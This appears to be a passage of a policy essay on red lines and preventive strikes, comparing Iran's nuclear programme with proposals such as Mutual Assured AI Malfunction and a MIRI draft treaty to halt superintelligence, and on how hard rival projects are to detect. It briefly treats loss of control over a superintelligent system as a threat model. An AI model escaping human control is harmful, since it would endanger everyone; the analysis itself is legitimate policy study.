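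He is right that a country's intentions determine whether it gets a red line at all. But intentions make a poor trigger because they can change without warning and inspectors can't measure them. Some hawks try to infer them from conduct, such as leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty or restricting inspections. Lebovic warns that conduct can mislead too, as it did in Iraq, where obstruction looked like proof of hidden weapons.

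Singh argued in 2012 that red lines help diplomacy and prevent conflict, because a rival that knows the limit is less likely to blunder into war. Noronha agrees that a target must know what is unacceptable, but he recommends a line that is "firm but not overly precise", placed early enough for the declarer to detect a breach in time to act.

### What an early line costs

A line drawn at the ability to build a weapon is easier to enforce than one drawn at a finished weapon, but harder to justify. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, and Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil do so without nuclear weapons. Banning enrichment in only one country looks discriminatory, and banning it everywhere would affect many states with no plans for a bomb.

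In the strike inequality (q × r × L > C), q, the chance that a country is building a bomb, can rise as its program advances, while r, the amount by which a strike would lower the project's chance of success, falls. As in the first example, L, the loss from a rival's bomb, is 100 and C, the cost of striking, is 30. If q is 0.2 and r is 0.8 when the country opens its first enrichment plant, the expected benefit of a strike is 16, too little to justify an attack. By the time the country is assembling a weapon, q may be 0.95, but r may have fallen to 0.2 because the material has been moved, and the benefit is 19. At a stage in between, with both at 0.6, the benefit is 36 and a strike is worthwhile. These numbers are invented and would differ for another rival, but the pattern may help explain why declarers are drawn to the middle of the process. The lines available there, stock sizes and enrichment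 levels, are the most arbitrary, while the natural stopping points, no enrichment and no test, are at the two ends.

Drawing the line at the ability to build a weapon also requires the target to give up more. Suppose the target expects a 0.7 chance of a successful strike if it defies the threat (s_d) and a 0.3 chance of being struck even if it complies (s_c). If a strike would do it 60 units of harm, complying reduces its expected harm by 24 ((0.7 − 0.3) × 60). Defying would give it a 0.3 chance (1 − 0.7) of keeping whatever the line forbids. If the line forbids only a weapon worth 50 units to it, complying gives up an expected 15, so the target complies. If the line also forbids an enrichment industry that brings the total to 90, complying gives up 27, so the target defies the same threat.

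This is the background to the long argument over "zero enrichment" in Iran. The Arms Control Association's *The Art of a New Iranian Nuclear Deal in 2025* argues that a complete ban is unnecessary because limits and monitoring can reduce the danger enough. The Washington Institute has published the opposite view, that work on advanced centrifuges, which the 2015 agreement largely permitted, opened Iran's most direct path to a rapid breakout. Both arguments have some force. While the agreement lasted, it kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, but Iran still had what it had learned about centrifuges after the limits ended.

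In 2019 the Trump administration tried a line based on time. *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail* (Nephew, 2019) describes it as ruling out any cut in Iran's breakout time, the one year it would need to make enough material for a bomb. Such a line is attractive because it protects the declarer's time to respond. But breakout time is an estimate, and the difference between nine days and five in the example above comes only from an assumption about waste. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits the following month, and the United States did not attack its nuclear plants as breakout time shrank from a year to weeks.

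### Deliberate vagueness and small steps

Noronha prefers some vagueness because an exact public line can seem to permit everything below it. If a government announces that it will attack when a rival enriches uranium to 90 per cent, it seems to accept enrichment to 60 per cent and work on detonators. It may also offend friendly governments. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its nuclear agreement with the United States, and American tolerance of Iranian enrichment makes that look like a bad deal. Noronha therefore suggests that governments privately keep a second, more exact set of lines, so that they notice when they have begun to accept what they once thought intolerable.

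A government can come to accept a rival's bomb in this way without making an obvious mistake. Suppose a rival builds a bomb in ten equal steps, and the bomb would do the declarer 100 units of harm while a strike would do it 30. Each step adds only 10 units, so a declarer that weighs each step separately never finds a reason to strike, even though the total is more than three times the harm from a strike. A private line fixed in advance can prevent this, provided that leaders don't revise it when the rival reaches it. Israel once warned that it would act before Iran's programme entered a "zone of immunity", beyond the reach of Israeli bombs, but it did not. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that repeatedly moving a red line gravely damages a government's credibility.

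Iran's work on weapons design in 2024 shows how hard it can be to tell when a state has crossed a line. For years, American intelligence agencies had reported that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed to produce a testable device. They dropped that statement in July 2024, after the discoveries of that spring. Officials still maintained that Iran had not renewed its weapons programme or decided to build a bomb. Each piece of research had another possible use, and none of it was a weapon. Brewer thinks Iran had come so close that the difference between having a capability and intending to use it could seem meaningless to decision-makers. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, Levite and Dalton describe this ambiguity as an especially acute problem for intelligence agencies and policymakers.

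Vague lines also weaken the threats of the state that draws them, as Iran found when it drew lines of its own. In the spring of 2024 Iranian officials began threatening to build a bomb if Israel went too far. One put the limit at an attack on Iranian soil, another at a threat to Iran's existence, and a general at even a threat against its nuclear sites. By early 2025 Israel had crossed nearly all of these lines, though not the one about Iran's existence, and Iran had not built a bomb. The inconsistency made it easier for Iran to avoid carrying out its threat, but it also gave Israel less reason to take the threat seriously.

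A vague line also leaves a cautious target unsure how to stay safe, and even a precise one may not help if the declarer has other limits in mind. In June 2023 Israeli officials indicated that Iran understood that enriching uranium to 90 per cent would cross Israel's red line. Iran kept its production at 60 per cent, but Israel attacked two years later, citing the size of the stockpile and Iran's work on weapons.

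## Proposals to treat a rival's superintelligence project as intolerable

Nobody has built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but since 2023 several researchers have proposed red lines against it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect the great powers to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. Other researchers want governments to agree to halt the most advanced AI development and to enforce the halt against anyone who carries on, with air strikes as a last resort.

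### Why a rival's project might be worth stopping

A state that built superintelligence and kept control of it might be able to dominate every other state. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop weapons its rivals couldn't match, and might even make their nuclear deterrents useless. It adds that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes. This is Fearon's commitment problem, but the shift in power is larger than the one a first nuclear bomb brings.

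The builder might also lose control of its system. Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and nobody knows how to ensure that a system far more capable than its makers would pursue the goals they intended. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI could outperform humans at every task. A failed nuclear programme mostly wastes its owner's money, but if these researchers are right to worry, a failed superintelligence project could harm everyone. A rival would therefore have reason to stop the project whether it expected success or failure.

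Specialists disagree about how much a lead would matter. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the first country to automate its AI research could turn a short lead into a long one. If automated research went ten times as fast, a six-month head start would yield five years of progress at the old pace, provided the rival couldn't automate its own research in the meantime.

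Fearon himself is sceptical. He thinks nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He concludes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that there would then be no single moment at which one country could impose its will on the rest.

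A government may be alarmed without settling this dispute, because the project's success would bring an enormous loss (L in the strike inequality) if the pessimists are right. President Bush used the same reasoning in his 2002 strategy, before the invasion of Iraq.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it succeeds. In September 2025, five months before the 2026 war, Hendrycks and Khoja compared this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

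*Superintelligence Strategy* makes recommendations and also claims that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because they have strong reasons to stop one another and the means to do it. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacentres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

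The recommendations are meant to make this situation less dangerous. Under them, governments would tell each other which developments they would consider threatening and how they would escalate in response. They would also build datacentres far from cities, accept inspections, and avoid fortifying their projects so heavily that rivals suspect a bid for dominance.

The responses begin with espionage and escalate to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on datacentres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that these wider hostilities would be punishment, whereas sabotaging the project itself is denial. Starting with the milder responses gives the rival a chance to back down and shows that the declarer is serious.

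Hendrycks's main example of a trigger is fully automated AI research, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". In a post that MIRI quotes, he described thousands of AIs doing this work and said it would probably take months, during which rivals could detect and disrupt it. Like a ban on assembling a nuclear weapon, this trigger comes late in the process. It is also imprecise, because AI systems already do much of the engineering for new ones, and their share could grow gradually until people have little left to do. An interviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, suggested that superhuman ability in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons would also trigger MAIM, and Hendrycks answered that it would depend.

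A state could comply with MAIM and still develop AI. Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a voluntary moratorium and an attempt by one country to win a monopoly. They want the United States to stay competitive and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Being allowed to develop AI reduces G in the target's inequality, the gain it gives up by complying. However, a target would struggle to know how much development its rivals would accept.

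Most earlier red lines applied only to the target. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons when it forbade Iran to have one. Under MAIM, the United States and China would each set a red line for the other and be bound by the same one. The United States could well be the first target, because its companies are ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

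### Having a reason to act and announcing a policy

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". Even if they are right about the incentives, governments may decide not to act. The United States had good reasons to stop China's nuclear weapons project but never threatened to do so.

MIRI asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage against AI projects, beyond export controls, if the incentives are so strong. Mazarr answers that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think in these terms. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead. Chinese experts, by most accounts, see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

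Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security officials in both countries understand the stakes, and that they routinely spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it. That is plausible, and sabotage might stay secret for years. But preparations can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them. Unless governments state their limits, MAIM is a prediction about what they would do and advice about what they should say.

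### A halt enforced against everyone

In a 2023 *TIME* article, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on developing the most advanced AI. If a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium, he wrote, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MAIM also includes attacks on datacentres, but Yudkowsky proposed using them to enforce a rule that the attackers had also accepted.

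Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft of such an agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first executive council, and the coalition would enforce the halt even in countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues think this is necessary because, if only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

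The draft's restrictions depend mainly on amounts of computing. It forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Companies had already exceeded the upper limit: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft also requires anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

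These limits resemble a cap on enriched uranium more than a ban on a finished bomb. Inspectors can count chips, and a violation would come well before anyone had superintelligence. In its criticism of MAIM, MIRI had recommended earlier triggers of this kind at chip factories and datacentres. But the limits are arbitrary, as enrichment levels are.

Improvements in training methods would also weaken the limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Compliance with these restrictions is much harder to verify, because a small team with ordinary equipment might do some of that research.

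The coalition would usually try diplomacy and sanctions first. If they failed, or there was no time for them, a member with credible evidence of a project could launch cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb AI hardware, either on another member's territory or in a country outside the agreement. The draft makes it harder to inspect a suspected site than to attack one, because an inspection needs the consensus of the executive council. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection on its own soil.

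The draft gives a target more assurance than most of the threats in this history did. It rules out regime change and the seizure of territory, and it requires an attacker to say publicly what would make it stop. President Bush's final ultimatum telling Saddam Hussein to leave Iraq would have broken these rules. A country that complied could keep using existing AI systems and develop specialised ones, such as systems for medical diagnosis.

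Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but they expect leaders to support a halt if they come to understand the danger. A government's estimate of the danger can determine whether it wants to continue. Suppose it values a superintelligence it controls at 100 and its own destruction at minus 1,000. If it sees a 1 per cent chance of losing control, the project is worth 89 to it. If it sees a 10 per cent chance, the project is worth minus 10, and the government would stop without being threatened. Force would be needed mainly against governments that did not share this fear, and they would also be the most likely to see a raid on their datacentres as plain aggression.

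Rendall and colleagues list recent calls for international limits or a moratorium, including a convention proposed by the philosopher William MacAskill and a plan from the AI Futures Project, both published in 2026.

### How critics responded

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr responded to *Superintelligence Strategy* within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and argued that it might not deter anyone, because a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. In the target's inequality, H (the extra harm from being struck) would then be close to zero, so even a small chance of success would make defiance worthwhile. They also had doubts about intelligence and military feasibility. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability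 Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on the difficulty of observing a rival's progress.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in September 2025. They argued that the aggressor is the state seeking total dominance, and that a rival threatening to sabotage its project is defending itself. In their view, poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also said the threat could be useful even against a state determined to continue, because it might push that state towards slower and safer methods or make it spend money protecting its datacentres. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to gain time, but gaining time is a lower standard than preventing superintelligence.

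They also defended leaving the trigger somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that vague threats deter, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The example also concerns an attack, which a state can avoid by doing nothing, whereas a country that wants to keep developing AI needs to know how far it can go before triggering a response.

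Several later proposals put more weight on reassurance. In his later essay, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might lower the risk of preventive war by showing rivals that it would not use a decisive lead to trample them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making AI infrastructure more resilient. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

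Mazarr also wants to hide, disperse and harden datacentres so that nobody expects an attack on them to succeed, but Hendrycks and Khoja think hardening them could look like a drastic escalation.

In late summer 2026, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, went further than most American analysts in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. He urged the government to plan for air strikes and cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres in case China was about to reach AGI. According to a French news article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he also called this the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, omits that warning. Planning for strikes is also much less than publicly threatening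 them, as shown by the Joint Chiefs' plan to bomb China's nuclear plants, which was never used.

### What governments have said

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have declared a rival's superintelligence project intolerable. A government could have given a warning privately, as Reagan did to Zia over enrichment, but no such warning has become public.

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which may slow Chinese developers. These export controls do not set a limit on Chinese AI development that the United States would enforce by attack. Washington has also loosened them several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought a Chinese project intolerable would be unlikely to let it buy such chips.

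President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said that the United States leads China and will stay ahead, in remarks quoted by Rendall and colleagues. This is a promise about American performance, so China can keep trying to catch up without defying it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China went further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. To a rival, such a programme could look like the bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to deter.

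Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American red line against a Chinese project could still be deterrence, and China could comply by not starting one. A Chinese red line against an American project would be closer to compellence, because American companies are already working towards automated AI research.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls for a US strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI. It recommends a detailed, mostly secret policy for officials and a short, deliberately less specific public statement. Such a strategy would protect American projects without forbidding anyone else's. It would also conflict with MAIM by threatening to penalise the sabotage MAIM relies on.

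The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closer to the language of red lines on 30 November 2026, in a statement that the UK Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction, the development Hendrycks proposed as a trigger. But Burnham proposed a principle for every country, including his own, and did not single out a rival's project or threaten to attack one. He plans to pursue the agreement through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

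## Detecting a superintelligence project and knowing who is behind it

A government that declared a rival's superintelligence project intolerable would need to know when the rival had crossed the line. This is easier with a nuclear bomb, because uranium enriched to 60 per cent has few civilian uses. The chips that might train a superintelligence also run chatbots and select advertisements, and a datacentre looks much the same from above whatever its chips are used for.

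The table lists the main candidate triggers and what a foreign government could learn about each without spies or inspectors.

| Trigger | What an outsider could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and purchases | Factory output, customs records, company accounts | Smuggled chips, and who uses chips after their sale |
| Datacentre construction and power use | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | What the computers are working on |
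| Size of a training run | An upper limit, from the size of the site | The actual number of operations |
| Tested abilities | Whatever released models can do | Models that a company keeps to itself |
| Degree of automated AI research | Company statements and the pace of new releases | Almost everything else |

### Chips and buildings

Satellites are good at finding the largest AI datacentres. These draw a gigawatt or more of power, take a year or longer to build, and need substations and long rows of cooling units that are visible in commercial satellite images. Analysts can use the cooling units to estimate how much heat a site can shed, and therefore roughly how many chips it can hold.

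A smaller site is much harder to pick out than a gigawatt one. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in training it might average 40 per cent of that. Over 90 days it would do about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 32,000 chips. With their cooling they would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as some 35,000 American homes but less than a twentieth of what a gigawatt site uses. They would fit in a converted factory that already had a strong grid connection. A secret project might not need its own building, since it could take over one hall of a publicly known datacentre.

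Counting chips has a similar weakness, because outsiders know much less about who uses advanced chips than about how many exist. They know the total fairly well, since a handful of companies make nearly all of them. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, while their leading AI laboratories use perhaps 15 per cent of it. The five best-supplied developers together probably had less than half. Most of the rest was used for other work, so a large purchase of chips is weak evidence of an attempt at superintelligence.

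Even the figures for well-known American companies are uncertain. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which uses up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI was not sure whether its power figures for OpenAI included this computing.

### Why the size of a training run is a poor trigger

The number of operations in a training run looks like a more exact trigger, and the draft agreement by researchers at MIRI relies on it, but people outside a company have trouble estimating that number. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected to a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said leading models take about a hundred times as many, which would be about 10²⁷.

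Four days later Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described its own models very differently. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high.

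Judging a training run by the size of the datacentre could overestimate it. A gigawatt datacentre could hold about 700,000 H100s, which could do more than 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. Someone looking at the building can calculate that maximum but can't tell whether the company used a twentieth of it on one training run and the rest on serving customers and trying out ideas.

The size of a training run is also an unreliable guide to what the model can do. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most capable model available when it came out in August 2025, but it took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

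Kaplan's disclosure started an argument within hours about whether governments could still enforce a slowdown by watching computers. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements. Under one proposal, advances in training methods would be published, on the assumption that inspectors would watch every cluster of chips big enough to exploit them. If capable models need fewer chips than expected, clusters too small to attract inspectors become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

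Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that a claim about "most" models allows for the strongest ones having used more computation. He guessed that a model as good as one of Anthropic's best from earlier in 2026 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the year's better methods. He also now thought his earlier estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ for some other Claude models was too high, which gives some support to Kaplan's point about outside estimates.

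A declarer could respond by lowering the limit, but a lower limit would catch many harmless projects. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 325 H100s for three months and half a megawatt of power. Plenty of companies could do that without coming close to superintelligence.

Computing power still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it for experiments as well as for the final training run. A country's stock of chips is a reasonable guide to whether it could attempt superintelligence soon, but a poor guide to whether anyone there is trying.

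### Testing what the models can do

A declaring state might prefer to forbid a dangerous ability, however much computing it took to produce. Anyone can test a released model for that ability, but companies also have unreleased models. Kaplan's charts include three of Anthropic's, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above the best Claude model on sale, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Outsiders knew about it only because Anthropic chose to put it on a chart.

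Testing is getting harder even for specialists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, found that one Claude model could work on tasks that would take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. MIRI adds that developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and that a finished model can gain abilities when somebody gives it better tools.

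In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss is better. He suggested that each company adopt limits based partly on loss, and not cross one until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks, including that loss does not measure the effect of the later training that made GPT-5 so capable. A foreign government would also have to rely on the company for the figure.

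### Automated research has no natural step

Hendrycks's main example of a trigger, fully automated AI research, is closer to what a rival would fear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes a way to measure progress towards it. The company grades each kind of research task on a scale from no AI involvement, through assistance and collaboration, to AI leading the work and finally doing it with no human involved. It estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, and did none of it entirely alone.

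There is no obvious figure at which a rival should act. A rival that chose 50 per cent would have roughly six months before Claude's share reached it, if the share kept rising by about four percentage points a month, the average since February. It would have only about five weeks if the share kept doubling every five or six weeks, which fits the same two figures. Anthropic published the August estimate on 17 September, when a good part of those five weeks had already passed.

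The only clear step on the scale is the last, where people are no longer involved. A declaring state that waited for it would be acting very late. The target could also keep a few employees to approve whatever the AI systems proposed, and truthfully say that humans were still involved. To distinguish real supervision from automatic approval, a foreign government would have to know how often those employees rejected a proposal.

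A rival would have trouble learning what percentage of a company's AI research is led by AI. For its own estimate, Anthropic's staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, office messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result. A spy would need much of the same material, and another company might sort its tasks differently and get a different percentage. Anthropic volunteered its figure, and outsiders' knowledge of automated research depends almost entirely on such voluntary and patchy releases, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The study concludes that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

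Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic at the company's invitation, an unusually good test of what inspectors could find. The team saw data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Over a year of work, that range runs from about five extra weeks of progress at the old pace to almost two extra years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that staff at both organisations were very unsure how to put the evidence together.

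Anthropic and METR also disagreed about thresholds. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company was less sure and said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's staff, who had read the private version, thought it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though they agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). If a company and evaluators it has invited in can disagree over whether a threshold has been crossed, a hostile government relying on satellite pictures and intercepted messages will find it even harder to tell.

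### Missed alarms and false alarms

In an August 2025 essay in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make with evidence this poor. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it was trying to build superintelligence, and sabotage what was actually a national cloud-computing service. Or it might miss a better design for AI models and do nothing until its rival was far ahead.

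Arnold thinks MAIM's proponents pay too much attention to chips, computing and datacentres, and too little to new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. His example of a missed advance is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold also counted at least a dozen American laboratories that China would have to watch, some spread over several sites, and a breakthrough at any one might come too fast for a rival to interpret.

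False alarms would be common even with good intelligence, because secret projects are rare. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in any month that a rival is secretly running fully automated AI research. Suppose also that an intelligence agency raises the alarm in 90 per cent of the months with such a project and 5 per cent of the months without one. Over 1,000 months, a project would exist in about 10, and the agency would raise the alarm in 9 of those. It would also raise the alarm in about 50 of the 990 months without a project. So only 9 of the 59 alarms, or about 15 per cent, would be correct.

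In the strike inequality, q would then be 0.15. With r at 0.5 and L at 100, the expected benefit of striking is 7.5, far below a cost of 30. But a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy it might put L at 1,000. The expected benefit then rises to 75, and the government attacks despite an 85 percent chance that there is nothing to attack. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the cost of striking would be well above 30, which may deter the government even though the weakness of its evidence would not.

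A second source of intelligence helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If another method with the same error rates also raised the alarm, the chance of a real project would rise from 15 per cent to 77. But two methods can produce the same mistake, as happened with the evidence on Iraq. An unusual but innocent order for chips could alarm both the people who read customs records and the people who photograph the datacentre where the chips end up. The agency could instead demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. If that cut false alarms to 1 per cent of innocent months but meant missing five real projects in ten instead of one, a third of its alarms would be right.

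### Inspections, and the threats meant to win them

Hendrycks and Khoja regard poor visibility as a danger of any race to superintelligence, but they think spying and agreed inspections could improve it. Chips could report their location, for instance, and AI systems could help inspect datacentres. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the transition at months or years, and that if waiting until research is automated proves too late, the same inspections could support an earlier red line.

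*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give governments the leverage to demand such inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a threat works only if the declarer can tell when the target has crossed the line, and the declarer would need the inspections to tell. The declarer could avoid this problem by threatening things unrelated to AI until the target admitted inspectors, but MIRI thinks that would be unprecedented and that states would resist it as blackmail.

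A government could instead make refusal of inspections the trigger, since anybody can see an inspector turned away. The UN's final demand to Iraq in 2002 worked partly like this, and it got inspectors in. But a government may refuse for reasons other than guilt. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", even though this was a friendly evaluation in the company's own country. An American company would be far more reluctant to show the same material to inspectors from China, and Arnold warns that it's hard to separate spying on a rival's progress from stealing the means to catch up.

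Hendrycks and Khoja's case is stronger if trust can build slowly. Governments could start by discussing what they can already see, then agree to modest checks because both sides fear a surprise. They would then need the threat less at the beginning, when it would be hardest to know whom to threaten.

What inspectors could verify depends on the rule. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose and hours of every job their chips run, and let auditors check the records. In their example, a company under no restriction uses 66 per cent of its computing to make AI more capable, and one that has agreed to slow down uses 20 per cent. They concede that a determined cheat could defeat basic logs, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

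That is accurate enough to distinguish 66 from 20, but it might not be enough to find one forbidden project. If a company had the equivalent of a million H100s and could misreport 6 per cent of its computing, it could secretly use the equivalent of 60,000, enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. This kind of auditing suits an agreement to slow down better than a red line that a single secret run could cross. It also covers only the chips that auditors know about.

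Anthropic has said it will bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk staff's. This could lead Americans to trust the company's figures more, but Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe evaluators whom an American company had let in.

### Whose project is it?

In his television address of October 1962, Kennedy said that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Americas as a Soviet attack. Attributing such a launch to the Soviet Union was not difficult, because the missiles belonged to the Soviet army. In AI, however, private companies run the leading projects, and their governments may not know what the newest models can do.

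International law usually holds a state responsible for a company's conduct only if the state directs or controls that conduct, or adopts it as its own. By that standard, the American government is not responsible for most of Anthropic's or OpenAI's research. A frightened rival would probably ask instead whether Washington could take over the results. Arnold notes that Chinese law already requires companies to assist the government whenever it asks.

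If a red line covers only state projects, a government can let companies do the forbidden work. If the line also covers companies, the government has to police them to avoid being attacked, and a company it fails to control could provoke an attack even though the country's leaders had not decided to cross the line. MIRI suggests that governments may be reluctant to restrain their companies in any case, for fear of losing the race.

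American companies also build and rent datacentres abroad, including in the Gulf states, so the forbidden work might be done in a third country, in a datacentre that one company owns and another uses to run its models. In that case, a warning addressed to Washington would not reach everyone who might be hit.

### Sabotage or an ordinary fault

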